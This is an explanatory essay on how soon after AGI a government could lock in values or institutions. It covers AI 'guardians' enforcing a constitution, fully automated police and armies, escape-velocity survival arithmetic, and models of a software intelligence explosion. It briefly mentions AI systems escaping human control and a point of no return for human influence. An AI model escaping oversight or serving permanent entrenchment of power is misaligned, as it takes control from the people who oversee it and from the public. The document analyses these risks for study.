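# How soon after AGI could values and institutions be locked in?

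## What would be installed, and from when the time is counted

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. Some philosophers and AI researchers think it would let whoever controls it fix a form of government, or a set of values, for millions of years. They call this lock-in. No past ruler came close to it, because rulers die, their successors want other things, and soldiers and officials sometimes refuse orders or change sides. AI systems do not age, their owners can copy them exactly, and they could do the work that every regime so far has needed people to do. If lock-in is possible at all, how soon after AGI it could come depends a good deal on what someone would have to build and on which events mark the start and end of the period.

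The most detailed case that lock-in is possible is Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. (Forethought is a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI.) The definition of AGI above is theirs. They set the bar at roughly human level because they think people understand that level better than superintelligence and their argument does not depend on anything smarter. The definition's cost condition also matters. In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, the AI forecaster Kokotajlo imagines a human-level system that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. Such a system would not yet be AGI in this sense, and no government could afford to staff a police force with it.

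### What counts as lock-in

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman say that an important feature of the future is locked in at a particular time if its long-run outcome is notably uncertain before then and far fewer outcomes have more than a trivial probability afterwards. Human extinction fits this definition, and so does a case in which many independent groups set off to settle space in different directions and nobody can ever coordinate them again.

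Value lock-in is the special case that concerns them most. Powerful actors might end up with any of many different values beforehand, but afterwards they all hold values from a much smaller set and are very unlikely to adopt any from outside it. They also count lock-in that ends before civilisation does, as long as it lasts millions of years and makes a real difference to how valuable the long-run future is.

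The probabilities here are those that an extremely well-informed observer would assign after watching millions of civilisations like ours, so lock-in could happen without anyone alive at the time noticing.

An older definition of lock-in is based on what people are able to do. In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) sorted existential catastrophes by what gets locked in: a world without humans, a world without civilisation, or a civilisation stuck in a terrible form. He defines lock-in as key aspects of the future becoming "almost impossible to change". Similarly, the wiki entry *Value lock-in* on the EA Forum, a discussion site, says that the values that shape the long-term future "can no longer be altered". Most people would probably understand the word this way.

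Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman reject defining lock-in as being almost impossible to change, and an example shows why. Suppose a government wants its constitution enforced for ever, so it builds AI guardians whose sole goal is to keep the constitution in force, and gives them control of the army. The guardians could suspend the constitution tomorrow, since they have all the weapons, but they never will. Whether the constitution is almost impossible to change depends on whether the guardians are counted among those who might change it. The probability that it changes is tiny either way, so a definition based on probability avoids the problem.

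The philosopher William MacAskill makes much the same point about human rulers in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). People in power could change their views and reshape society, but in many scenarios they won't, and he regards some of these scenarios as central examples of lock-in.

The three authors concede that the probabilistic definition treats a rash ruler who freezes a first guess the same as a thoughtful society that has reflected for so long that it is unlikely to change its mind. The definition is also vague. MacAskill notes that nobody has said how much uncertainty is "notable" or how large a reduction is "significant", and he treats lock-in as a large amount of predictable dependence on earlier events. Formation Research, which works on lock-in risks, prefers a definition that is easier to measure, under which a feature is locked in if it stays constant, within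 some margin of error, over a long stretch of time. The Great Wall of China meets that standard. MacAskill's example of the United States or China becoming the world's dominant power after superintelligence might not, because the winner's form of government could change many times, even though it could still matter enormously which country had won.

A locked-in institution can also allow change by one chosen route while staying stable against everything else. For example, citizens might be able to amend a constitution by vote, though nobody could overthrow it by force. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think such an arrangement could plausibly be good. A government that wants its constitution to last forever may be a tyranny or a cautious democracy, and both would use many of the same mechanisms.

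### What the government would have to build

MacAskill describes how a government that already dominates the world could lock in a constitution. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and gives it the goal of enforcing it, along with the means to do so. The AGI might run the country, or every military and police system might obey the constitution, prevent anyone from building systems that don't, and refer unclear cases to the AGI. The government stores copies of the AGI's neural weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) in several places so that no single accident can destroy it. Because the working systems keep learning, the government also reloads the original from time to time to check that they still have the goal they started with. MacAskill compares this to a Supreme Court that could call up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton and ask them what they meant.

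The government therefore has three things to install. One is a set of AI systems that keep a goal. Written constitutions do this badly because their drafters cannot foresee every case. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out that nobody can determine what the Bible's writers would have thought about dilemmas created by new technology, because they did not record enough of their views. An AGI could spend a long time going through edge cases with the drafters, and later officials could question it about new ones. It would also have to keep the same goal while learning about a changing world. That is harder than storing the goal, but there are ways to test a system and reset it if it drifts.

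The government also needs automated enforcement, meaning AI systems that watch people, judge them and use physical force without the cooperation of human staff. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) observe in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that even dictators now depend on a coalition of supporters who can desert them. A police force and army of drones and robots that always obeyed orders would end that dependence, and with it the risk that the regime's own soldiers join a revolution or stand aside. But rebels sometimes defeat a state whose forces stay loyal, and the government's only protection against that is to be far stronger than its population.

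That strength comes from controlling enough power stations, factories, computing capacity and weapons to hold off rivals. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that a dominant institution would have to stop others from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a competitor of similar strength, or leaving to settle parts of space it does not govern. It would also want its own loyal systems to produce its energy and materials, so that the population could not seriously harm it by stopping work.

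The example involves world dominance, but MacAskill does not think this is strictly necessary. A single country could do all this within its own borders, and the result would last if the country later became dominant or could keep a stable share of world power. Two countries could also bind their armies to an AI-enforced treaty if each could verify what the other's machines would do.

### What Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman claim

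They make three claims, all of which take AGI as given.

The first claim is that people could preserve very detailed specifications of values far into the future without losing any information. This rests mostly on ordinary computer science. If a government stores many copies of the same data, the chance that random damage alters most of them falls exponentially with the number of copies. Computation can be protected in a similar way, by running each part on several machines and taking the most common answer. A calculation of *w* steps then takes a number of steps proportional to *w* log *w*, which is manageable even when *w* is huge. Keeping copies in distant places protects against earthquakes and fires.

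They also claim that, with enough investment, people could build AGI-based institutions that would very probably pursue such values competently and faithfully. These institutions would continue until something external stopped them or the values implied that they should stop.

The last claim is that if most of the world's economic and military powers jointly founded an institution of this kind and equipped it to defend itself against attackers, it could last for at least millions of years and perhaps for trillions. The claim also applies to an institution that already has uncontested military and economic dominance.

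They call the arguments about storing values and resisting disruption solid. They are less sure that AI systems would stay faithful. They know of no credible objection to total stability, but they also have no argument that rules out every source of drift. They are most confident that a society could stay stable for millions of years on Earth, because it could do so by stagnating completely. They also think it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years, leaving aside encounters with aliens.

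The three authors make claims about what is feasible, not forecasts, and they say that perhaps almost nobody would choose to build an institution whose goal they could not later change. They also don't claim that lock-in would be feasible as soon as AGI exists, since developers might need more time to produce AI with the right stabilising characteristics. Their standard is what well-resourced actors could reasonably develop if they wanted to, and they don't estimate how many years that would take. Lock-in could even become feasible early, because AI that is still well below human level in some areas might be enough.

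For timing, the most important limit of *AGI and Lock-in* is its assumption about power. Its claim about millions of years starts from an institution that already dominates the world, or from an agreement among most of the powers that could oppose it. A government with neither would first have to get one or the other. The paper's argument doesn't cover the years or decades that would take, but any answer to how soon lock-in could come must include them.

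### Four dates

People who say that lock-in could come "soon after AGI" may mean any of several dates, and the constitution example helps distinguish them.

AGI arrives when any developer has a system that meets the definition, whether or not the government in the example owns it. Lock-in becomes technically feasible when a rich and determined government could build guardians that keep their goal and machines that enforce it, even if nobody has begun. Installation is complete when the guardians run the courts and the army, and the government controls enough industry to keep them supplied and defended. The point of no return is the moment after which lock-in is very likely, whether or not installation is complete.

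The first three would usually come in that order, although AI short of AGI could bring feasibility forward. The timing of the point of no return can vary much more. Kokotajlo defines it as the day when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI, but adds that they will probably lose influence gradually over an extended period. It might come years before or after AI visibly speeds up the world economy.

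Kokotajlo draws a historical parallel with European expansion. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, and other societies could do little to reverse that. Yet growth in world output did not pick up much until around 1850. Kokotajlo warns against relying heavily on the analogy, and is thinking mainly of AI systems that escape human control. But the reasoning also applies to a human government, which might be able to disable its opponents well before it could transform an economy.

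MacAskill goes further and suggests that the point of no return might come well before the mechanisms of lock-in exist, if rulers can use each period in power to secure a longer one. The mechanisms could also come first. If the guardians are in place and working, but the president can still switch them off and has not decided whether to, installation is complete but the future is still open. MacAskill allows that even a world dictator might later give up power or change their mind.

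### The argument for fast entrenchment

Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (2026) describes a common view that it is better not to settle consequential matters before an intelligence explosion (a burst of AI progress driven by AI itself), because people will understand more later and will have had time to reflect. If a government could make its constitution impossible to change within five years of AGI, that understanding would come too late to help. If this took fifty years, two generations of voters would have the chance to find and fix mistakes first.

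MacAskill expects the relevant technologies to arrive "over a period of just years or decades", which is a wide range. The case for the short end needs six premises:

1. **AI improves very fast after AGI.** MacAskill and Moorhouse think it more likely than not that a century's worth of technological progress would fit into a decade that begins soon after AI matches human researchers.
2. **Developers can soon make its goals stable.** The government can trust its guardians to want the same thing after years of learning and after many replacements.
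3. **Enforcement can soon run without people.** AI systems can watch, judge and use force even if every police officer and soldier walks out.
4. **Industry can build the physical means quickly.** Once robots can make more robots and factories, MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest, industrial output could double every few years or even months.
5. **Those in power adopt the new systems quickly.** MacAskill expects them to have strong incentives, since the same surveillance that protects a regime could also help to stop someone from releasing an engineered disease.
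6. **Nobody else can react in time.** Foreign rivals cannot catch up or intervene, and citizens cannot organise, before the government's lead becomes decisive.

The premises depend on one another. Rapid AI progress would shorten the work on stable goals, enforcement and robots, because AI systems would do much of that work. It would do less to speed up human decisions, such as those of a parliament, a general who distrusts the new machines, or a foreign government considering war. The tasks can also overlap. The government could build its robot factories while it was still testing its guardians, so the total wait is closer to the length of the slowest task than to the sum of all of them.

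If one of the first five premises is false, lock-in would probably come later, though every claim in *AGI and Lock-in* could still be true. If the sixth is false, rivals or citizens might prevent lock-in altogether.

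## Why a temporary hold on power might be enough

A government that wanted to fix its constitution permanently would only need to stay in power long enough to develop the means of staying in power longer. MacAskill calls this idea "lock-in escape velocity". His 2025 essay for Forethought gives the example of a newly formed world government whose leaders can make it very probable that they will stay in power for 10 years. They use those years to make another 20 very probable, then use the 20 to secure 40, and so on.

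Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman had described a similar process two years earlier in *AGI and Lock-in*. A dominant government might at first secure only a few decades of stability, then extend that to a few centuries as it learned to build more reliable AI. It could also put off deciding what to lock in. A group unsure of its values could begin by making society stable in other ways, and become less likely to change course as its members made up their minds. Its values might then be locked in gradually, rather than at a single identifiable moment.

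Nobody has to plan lock-in in advance. In Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia* (2025), MacAskill says that a group might at first keep itself in power and only later start to lock in laws or values.

This is why the point of no return could come before permanent lock-in is technically feasible. MacAskill thinks reaching escape velocity is probably already possible, given how soon AGI may come.

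### How fast the risk has to fall

Let *p*₁ be the chance that the government loses power during its first term, *p*₂ the chance that it loses power during its second term if it has survived the first, and so on. Its chance of surviving *n* terms is

(1 − *p*₁) × (1 − *p*₂) × … × (1 − *p*ₙ).

As long as no single term is certain to end in failure, this product levels off above zero if and only if the risks *p*₁ + *p*₂ + *p*₃ + … add up to a finite number. For small risks, the logarithm of 1 − *p* is roughly −*p*, so the logarithm of the survival chance is roughly minus the running total of the risks. If that total grows without limit, the chance of survival goes to zero.

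The table starts with a 20% risk in the first term and uses MacAskill's terms of 10, 20, 40 years and so on.

| Terms survived | Years elapsed | Risk halves each term | Risk is 20%, then 20%/2, 20%/3, 20%/4 … | Risk stays at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 70 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| 5 | 310 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 10,230 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.11 |
| No end | – | 0.65 | 0 | 0 |

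A government has about a 65% chance of lasting forever if its risk of falling starts at 20% and halves each term. If the risk stays at 20%, the government will almost certainly fall eventually, even though it is likely to survive any particular term. It will also almost certainly fall if the risk is 20% divided by the number of the term (20%, 10%, 6.7%, 5% and so on), because the risk shrinks towards zero too slowly.

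So for MacAskill's story to work, the leaders need more than a high chance of surviving each term. That chance has to rise from one term to the next, even though each term is twice as long as the last.

But lock-in doesn't require lasting forever. If the risk stays at 20% per term and the terms keep doubling in length, the government still has about a 1 in 40 chance of lasting a million years. If the risk were 20% per decade instead, its chance of lasting even a thousand years would be about 2 in 10 billion.

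Suppose that "very likely" means 90%. On the same numbers, the government whose risk halves has a 65% chance of permanence when it takes power, 81% once it has survived its first term, and 90% once it has survived its second, so it passes the point of no return after 30 years. A government that began with a 5% risk and halved it each term would pass that point on its first day, before it had built most of what it would need.

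It would be hard to tell from outside whether a regime's risk of losing power was halving each term. The Communist Party took power in Russia in November 1917, and by the end of 1987 it had survived terms of 10, 20 and 40 years. It fell four years later. An observer might have started by assuming that the party's risk was 20% in the first term, and that it was equally likely to halve each term or stay the same. Seventy years of survival would have raised the probability of halving from 50% to only 57%.

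### Dictators and their successors

In an extract on Econlib (2005), the economist Bryan Caplan asked whether totalitarian regimes were short-lived by nature or by accident. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted just over 12 years and ended in military defeat. The Soviet and Chinese regimes became much less severe after Stalin and Mao died, because their successors wanted something different. Caplan concludes that how long such regimes last depends mainly on succession, and that the greatest technological danger is anything that solves the problem of succession for them.

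Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford University, used databases of political leaders to estimate how age affects a ruler's chance of losing power. In a podcast interview (Wiblin and Harris 2018, *Oxford's Anders Sandberg on solar flares, the annual risk of nuclear war*), he says that authoritarian rulers stay in power for something like 12 years on average, and would last about four years longer if they did not age. Few dictators die at home in bed, and most are removed by the people around them.

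Caplan is much more worried. Wiblin and Harris report that he put the chance of an ageless Stalin still ruling Russia in 2018, 65 years after Stalin's actual death, at 80%. That implies a risk of losing power of about 0.3% a year. A ruler with a constant yearly risk and an expected reign of 16 years, Sandberg's average for ageless rulers, would have less than a 2% chance of lasting 65 years.

Much of the gap comes from comparing different rulers. Sandberg finds that the risk is high at first, falls as a ruler gets rid of competitors, and later rises slowly, partly because of age. By 1953 Stalin had been removing competitors for decades. The few most secure rulers matter more for lock-in than the average one, and Sandberg's data are weak on them because every ruler in the data was ageing. Still, the estimate is evidence against the idea that ending ageing would be enough by itself.

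A leader's death also often leaves the political system in place. According to *When Dictators Die* (2016), an article in the *Journal of Democracy*, 11 of the world's 55 dictators were 69 or older, and the systems they had built were likely to outlive most of them. This is consistent with Caplan's account, because a regime can stay in power while its aims change. The Chinese Communist Party has ruled since 1949, but Deng Xiaoping moved it towards a market economy. Deng also introduced term limits and favoured collective leadership, and Xi Jinping has ended both, according to Prospect magazine. The party has survived, but its leaders have repeatedly undone their predecessors' arrangements, which would be a failure for anyone trying to lock in values.

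A founding dictator's successors are often milder. One participant in Econlib's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary Part 6* suggests that the founder eliminates everyone who is nearly as ruthless, leaving only gentler people to take over. North Korea may have avoided this by passing power from father to son, though another participant doubts that inheritance selects for effective brutality.

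Even a ruler with total control can fail to control what the next ruler does. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman give the example of the pharaoh Akhenaten, who suppressed the worship of every god but one and put up monuments whose names meant they would last forever. After he died, the old religion gradually returned and many of the monuments came down.

The United States is MacAskill's most hopeful case for long influence. He suggests that the Founding Fathers may turn out to have made some of their values last for an extremely long time, if the country wins the race to superintelligence and AI then enforces institutions based on those values. The Constitution has lasted, in a modified form, but people pick it as an example because it survived. Its risk of failing also did not fall steadily, since the Civil War came more than seventy years after it was written.

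Some rulers became safer for a while, and some regimes outlived their founders, but the historical record contains nothing close to a risk of losing power that keeps halving. There is weak evidence that today's autocrats are better at keeping power. The political scientist Nyrup finds that the average age of dictators has risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, while that of democratic leaders has stayed at about 55. Better strategies for staying in power could explain this, but so could better medicine.

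### What AGI would change

Governments fall for many reasons, and the risks add up. To last forever, a government has to reduce every one of them fast enough, so the outcome depends on the risk that declines most slowly. If it removed every risk except a constant 1% chance per decade of foreign conquest, it would have a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years and about a 1 in 23,000 chance of lasting ten thousand.

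Karnofsky (2021), in *Weak point in "most important century"*, gives reasons why past rulers could not keep things as they were. (The title refers to his series arguing that this century may be the most important in history.) He points out that people die and new generations replace them, governments can monitor only a little of what happens in their territory, droughts and other natural events upset their plans, and many of today's governments want to improve society rather than freeze it. Karnofsky thinks very advanced technology could weaken all of these causes of change. He treats competition between societies separately, because he sees no particular reason why technology would end it.

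AGI is important to the idea of escape velocity because it might reduce several causes of collapse at once. Without it, a government can secure a first term and perhaps a second, but has no known way to keep reducing its risk of collapse.

A government in power before AGI would therefore mainly need to last until AGI arrives and then get control of it. A ruler with a constant risk of losing power of about 8% a year, which corresponds to an average reign of 12 years, has about a two-thirds chance of still being in power when AGI arrives if it is five years away, and about a one-in-five chance if it is twenty years away. The sooner AGI comes, the less stable a government needs to be beforehand, so an ordinary hold on power might be enough.

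That supports MacAskill's view that someone could already be on a path to lock-in. It is much weaker support for the idea that anyone could pass the point of no return before AGI, meaning that lock-in would already be very likely. The government would have to survive until AGI, gain control of it, hold off its rivals, and still want lock-in by then. Even if it had a 90% chance at each step, given success at the earlier ones, its overall chance would be only about 66%.

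### Would competition keep things changing?

The economist Robin Hanson doubts most of this. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), he argues that MacAskill infers too much from the fact that AI systems need not die. Hanson points out that firms, clubs, cities and nations are also roughly immortal, yet their values often change greatly. Software can be copied forever, but it "consistently rots". He adds that immortality doesn't let anyone take over the world, since it is easy to imagine many immortals competing.

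Hanson thinks only one of MacAskill's scenarios comes close to producing a single lasting power: a "foom", in which one AI system very quickly becomes more capable than everyone else combined. He is sceptical of that scenario, and adds that even a power that dominated Earth would probably face competition from aliens in roughly a billion years.

The point about aliens hardly matters here, because a government could lock in its values for many millions of years first. The point about changing values is more serious. But the institution Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe would rely on more than immortality. It could also reload its original AI systems, whereas a nation has no stored copy of its founders to consult. Hanson's examples show that long-lived things change when nobody can do this, but not whether reloading would keep an institution's values the same.

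Competition is the hardest objection to answer, and Karnofsky concedes much of it. He calls lock-in one of the weakest points in his series, describes his earlier discussion of it as "pretty hand-wavy", and says that most of his argument would survive without it. But he gives three ways military competition might end. Whoever first automates science might turn a lead of a few months into the equivalent of several centuries of progress. The major powers might divide up the galaxy and agree, perhaps enforceably, to leave one another alone. Or settlements in space might be easier to defend than to attack.

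None of the three is certain, and the first depends on AI improving very quickly, which Hanson disputes. If all three fail, competition could leave the government with the same risk of losing power in every term, and it would eventually fall.

Competition could also narrow the range of possible futures without any government choosing the result. Karnofsky describes a galaxy in which the most ambitious, productive and aggressive digital beings outcompete everyone else. Hanson distinguishes this kind of convergence from a takeover. Such convergence would still count as lock-in under a definition based on probabilities.

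Another reply to the sceptics is that an open society also has to survive. Karnofsky points out that a society that avoids lock-in this year could still choose it next year, while a few years under a government that wants lock-in might have permanent effects. If the chance of lock-in were a constant 1% a year, the cumulative chance would reach one half in 69 years. Keeping the future open for very long would require the annual risk to fall, and Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman observe that keeping it low permanently would itself require some stabilisation.

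The risk may depend on how many independent countries there are. In a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within a thousand years and last at least another thousand. He raised it to 25% if the number of countries fell to one, and lowered it to 0.1% if the number did not fall. These are one person's guesses, made without AGI in mind, but the gap between them shows how much weight he gives to outside competition. Citizens of a totalitarian state can see that people elsewhere live better. The state also has to expose its future leaders to foreign ideas or fall behind its rivals.

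### Why leaders might hurry, and why some might wait

Rapid change would make even a temporary hold on power harder to keep. A government with a 2% chance of falling in an ordinary year has an 18% chance of falling in an ordinary decade. If AI squeezed a century's worth of upheaval into ten years, and the risk rose in proportion, that chance would be 87%. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think such turmoil could push leaders to make society far more stable just to keep their power, or their lives, for a normal lifespan. Once they had built the basic systems, making them last much longer might take little extra effort.

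This gives leaders a strong reason to start early, but it also means that many of those who try will fail.

MacAskill adds other motives. Leaders who could live indefinitely would gain much more from staying in power and would have a selfish reason to care about the distant future. People with sincere ideals might think it reckless to leave those ideals unprotected, since a fascist government might one day take over. Leaders have also tried to crush rival values before. Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, killed about 200,000 people, and the sect had disappeared from Europe by 1350.

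Other leaders might prefer to wait until people have had longer to think. MacAskill suggests that they could use the logic of escape velocity too. The country that leads in AI might pause frontier development for one month, which it could perhaps do alone without losing its lead. Its leaders might then see that they needed another month, and later several more. A short pause is much easier to agree to than a ban lasting decades, and leaders could decide on each extension with better information and AI advice.

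He also imagines the leading country inviting every other country to a convention that would have one month to write a constitution for the world after AGI. The delegates could adopt a temporary constitution for a year, then renegotiate it, and repeat this for as long as they needed.

Hanson sees a danger in such plans, because a central power strong enough to make the whole world stop and reflect, or to limit competition between nations, might also be strong enough to lock in its own values. He expects values to converge much faster under such a power than under open competition. A convention that can renew its own temporary constitution could use its first term to extend its hold on power.

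## How fast AI would improve once it does AI research

The premise that AI would improve very fast after AGI rests on a feedback loop. An AI company can improve its systems by using more computing power (compute) or by improving its software, which includes training methods, data and everything else besides the chips. If AI could do all of the software work, each improvement would give the company more and better researchers to find the next one. Eth and Davidson, in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), call it a software intelligence explosion if this loop makes progress keep accelerating with a fixed stock of chips. Such an explosion could happen very quickly because it wouldn't require new chip factories.

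An intelligence explosion could start before AGI. AI wouldn't need to be able to patrol a street or run a court to do AI research, so a company might automate its own research while many other jobs still need people. AGI would then arrive partway through the explosion, or even near its end, and whoever controlled the AGI would soon have systems well beyond human level.

### Davidson and Houlden's model

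*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) is the most detailed attempt to quantify the loop. Its model starts when an AI company replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. The company's compute stays fixed from then on.

Let *S* be the level of AI software. It doubles when someone finds an improvement as useful as being able to run twice as many copies of the AI on the same chips. Software improves at the rate

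d*S*/d*t* = *a* × *R*^λ × *S*^(1 − β)

where *R* is the research input, which combines cognitive labour *L* with compute for experiments *C*:

*R* = (*bL*)^α × (*cC*)^(1 − α)

Because AI does the research, labour grows in proportion to software, so *L* = *dS*. The constants *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* only set the starting pace. The exponent α measures how much thinking counts relative to experiments. The exponent λ is below 1 because researchers working in parallel duplicate some of one another's work. The exponent β measures how much harder improvements become to find once researchers have found the easy ones.

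Putting the three equations together, with *C* fixed, the growth rate of software is proportional to *S*^(λα − β). Better software speeds research up through λα and slows it down through β. Davidson and Houlden call the ratio of the two the returns to software research:

*r* = λα / β

This ratio, *r*, is also the number of times software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles, which researchers can try to measure. Progress accelerates only if *r* is greater than 1. If *r* is 2, doubling the effort makes software four times as good, which adds more labour than the next doubling needs, so progress speeds up. If *r* is one half, software becomes only about 1.4 times as good, which adds too little labour to keep up the pace. Each doubling of software takes 2^(β − λα) times as long as the one before.

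With the model's median inputs, these equations alone would make software infinitely good in about eleven months, which is impossible. The model therefore includes a ceiling on how good software can get, since no software could make a pocket calculator perform as well as a top expert. Each doubling lowers *r* by the same amount, and *r* reaches zero at the ceiling.

### The inputs and what comes out

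The new workforce does 900 times as much thinking as the people it replaces, but software progress speeds up by much less because the workforce has the same chips for its experiments and much of its work overlaps. Davidson and Houlden assume that software improves between 2 and 32 times as fast as before, with a median of 8. Most of their evidence suggests a larger speedup. Survey answers from five AI researchers imply about 10 times, the model's equations give 15, and two other methods give 21 and 28. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower number because earlier AI systems would already have found some of the easy improvements.

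Davidson and Houlden start their estimate of *r* with image recognition, where the research group Epoch found that training efficiency doubled about 1.4 times each time the number of researchers doubled. They double this figure because more efficient training also produces more capable AI, then raise it to about 4 to account for improvements made after the main training run. They then reduce it in several steps to 1.2, mainly because the explosion would bring no new chips and because returns should worsen as software approaches its ceiling. Their range is 0.4 to 3.6.

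The adjustment for capability matters most, because without it the same reasoning gives an *r* of about 0.6, and progress would slow after the initial jump. An appendix that counts only efficiency gains still puts *r* between 1 and 2, but it leaves out most of the downward adjustments.

Davidson and Houlden's weakest input is the ceiling on improvement, which they place 6 to 16 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) above the starting point. A person learns over a lifetime using perhaps 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and they assume that training the first automated researchers takes 10²⁸, so matching the efficiency of human learning would account for about four orders of magnitude. The rest comes from guesses about how far a machine could surpass the brain with better data and fewer biological limits. Chips and software together have recently improved about tenfold a year, so the ceiling is 6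 to 16 years away at that rate.

Davidson and Houlden then ran the model many times with inputs drawn from these ranges. They found about a 60% chance that the explosion would compress at least three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress at least ten. These are years of total progress at the recent pace. They attribute half of that progress to software, so three years of progress from software alone would require six years' worth of software improvement. For comparison, three years separated OpenAI's GPT-2, whose output was mostly incoherent, from the first ChatGPT.

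Davidson and Houlden cite an estimate by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt that implies six years of progress would turn 30,000 expert-level AI systems, each thinking at 30 times human speed, into 30 million superintelligent ones, each thinking at 120 times human speed.

On the median inputs, most of the speed comes from the initial jump, when AI replaces the human researchers, and the feedback loop adds little. *r* starts at 1.2 and drops below 1 after about five months, when software is one-sixth of the way to the ceiling (measured in orders of magnitude). By then the pace has risen from 8 times the old rate to only 10 or 11 times.

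### What happens if *r* is below 1

Davidson and Houlden estimate that software had recently been doubling every three months. An eightfold speed-up cuts that to about 11 days. If *r* is exactly 1 and there is no ceiling, every later doubling also takes about 11 days, so the ten doublings in a thousandfold gain take just under four months. At the old pace they would have taken two and a half years.

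The table repeats the calculation for other values of *r*, still without a ceiling. It uses the authors' median for λα, which is 0.3.

| *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for a thousandfold gain | Time for a millionfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 37% longer | 22 months | 44 years |
| 0.6 | 15% longer | 8 months | 3 years |
| 1 | the same | 4 months | 7 or 8 months |
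| 1.2 | 3% shorter | 3 months | 5 or 6 months |
| 2.4 | 11% shorter | 2 months | 3 months |

The first thousandfold gain comes within a year unless *r* is very low. After that, *r* matters far more. If *r* is 0.6, the pace of improvement falls back to its old level after 15 doublings, or about a year and a half. It then keeps falling until the company gets more chips.

Even if *r* were low, the company would still have its automated researchers. This matters for lock-in because Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's argument requires only AI of roughly human ability. A government with a huge staff of such systems could do a lot of work on its guardians and police software even if AI had nearly stopped improving.

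### Reasons to expect less

The model may understate how much AI research depends on experiments. In its formula, doubling the labour raises the research input by the same percentage however few chips each researcher has, so extra thinking can make up for any shortage of compute. If research depends more heavily on experiments, extra thinking would soon add almost nothing. Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms have historically reduced the compute that experiments need, so a fixed stock of chips could run more of them. AI researchers interviewed by the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's forecasting group, also thought that losing nine-tenths of their compute would slow them by only 40%. But automation on the scale Davidson and Houlden imagine would leave about one nine-hundredth as much compute for each hour of human-speed thought. Nobody has worked under those conditions, so the interviews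 are weak evidence about them.

In 2025, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubted that a software explosion would continue for more than one order of magnitude of algorithmic progress. Davidson and Houlden expect at least several. If Erdil and Barnett are right, a company might make about a year's worth of progress in three months and then have to wait for more chips.

Training time is an easier problem, because a company could use some of its software gains to shorten training runs. These can take months, which seems too slow if software doubles every 11 days. Davidson and Houlden tried a version of their model in which training time has to halve whenever the pace of software progress doubles, and each halving requires one extra doubling of software. Their main results changed by no more than two percentage points. Their very rough median estimate is that, when progress is accelerating, the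 pace doubles once for every five doublings of software, so one extra doubling usually makes little difference.

They admit that all their inputs involve guesswork and that readers should take at most one significant figure seriously. The model also assumes that nobody pauses to check whether the new systems are safe or even to understand them, but companies might choose to. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that AI companies agree on limits and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor AI well enough. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, supports shared measures for setting such a pace. If companies kept to limits like these, the speed of the explosion would depend partly on how quickly people learned to monitor AI.

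Other assumptions make the model too cautious, such as holding compute fixed when it would probably keep growing during the explosion. Some people have expected much faster change. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 2013 of "months or years, or days or seconds", and in 2014 Nick Bostrom considered days or weeks plausible. Davidson and Houlden, however, think even 30 years of progress in one year would require a major change in how AI works or an extremely distant ceiling.

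### AI research in 2026

There was little direct evidence about AI doing AI research when Davidson and Houlden wrote, but there is now much more. Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, as Patel (2026) reports in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*.

OpenAI's agents have also improved, though unevenly. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents, working without human help, finished 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models. OpenAI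 still describes people as "central to AI development", according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026).

These figures count tasks, so they don't measure how much faster AI is improving as a result. A company could automate nine-tenths of its work and still have to wait for the other tenth. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the overall effect by spending 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data and interviewing about 15 of its staff. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice their earlier pace, and that METR tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

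The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

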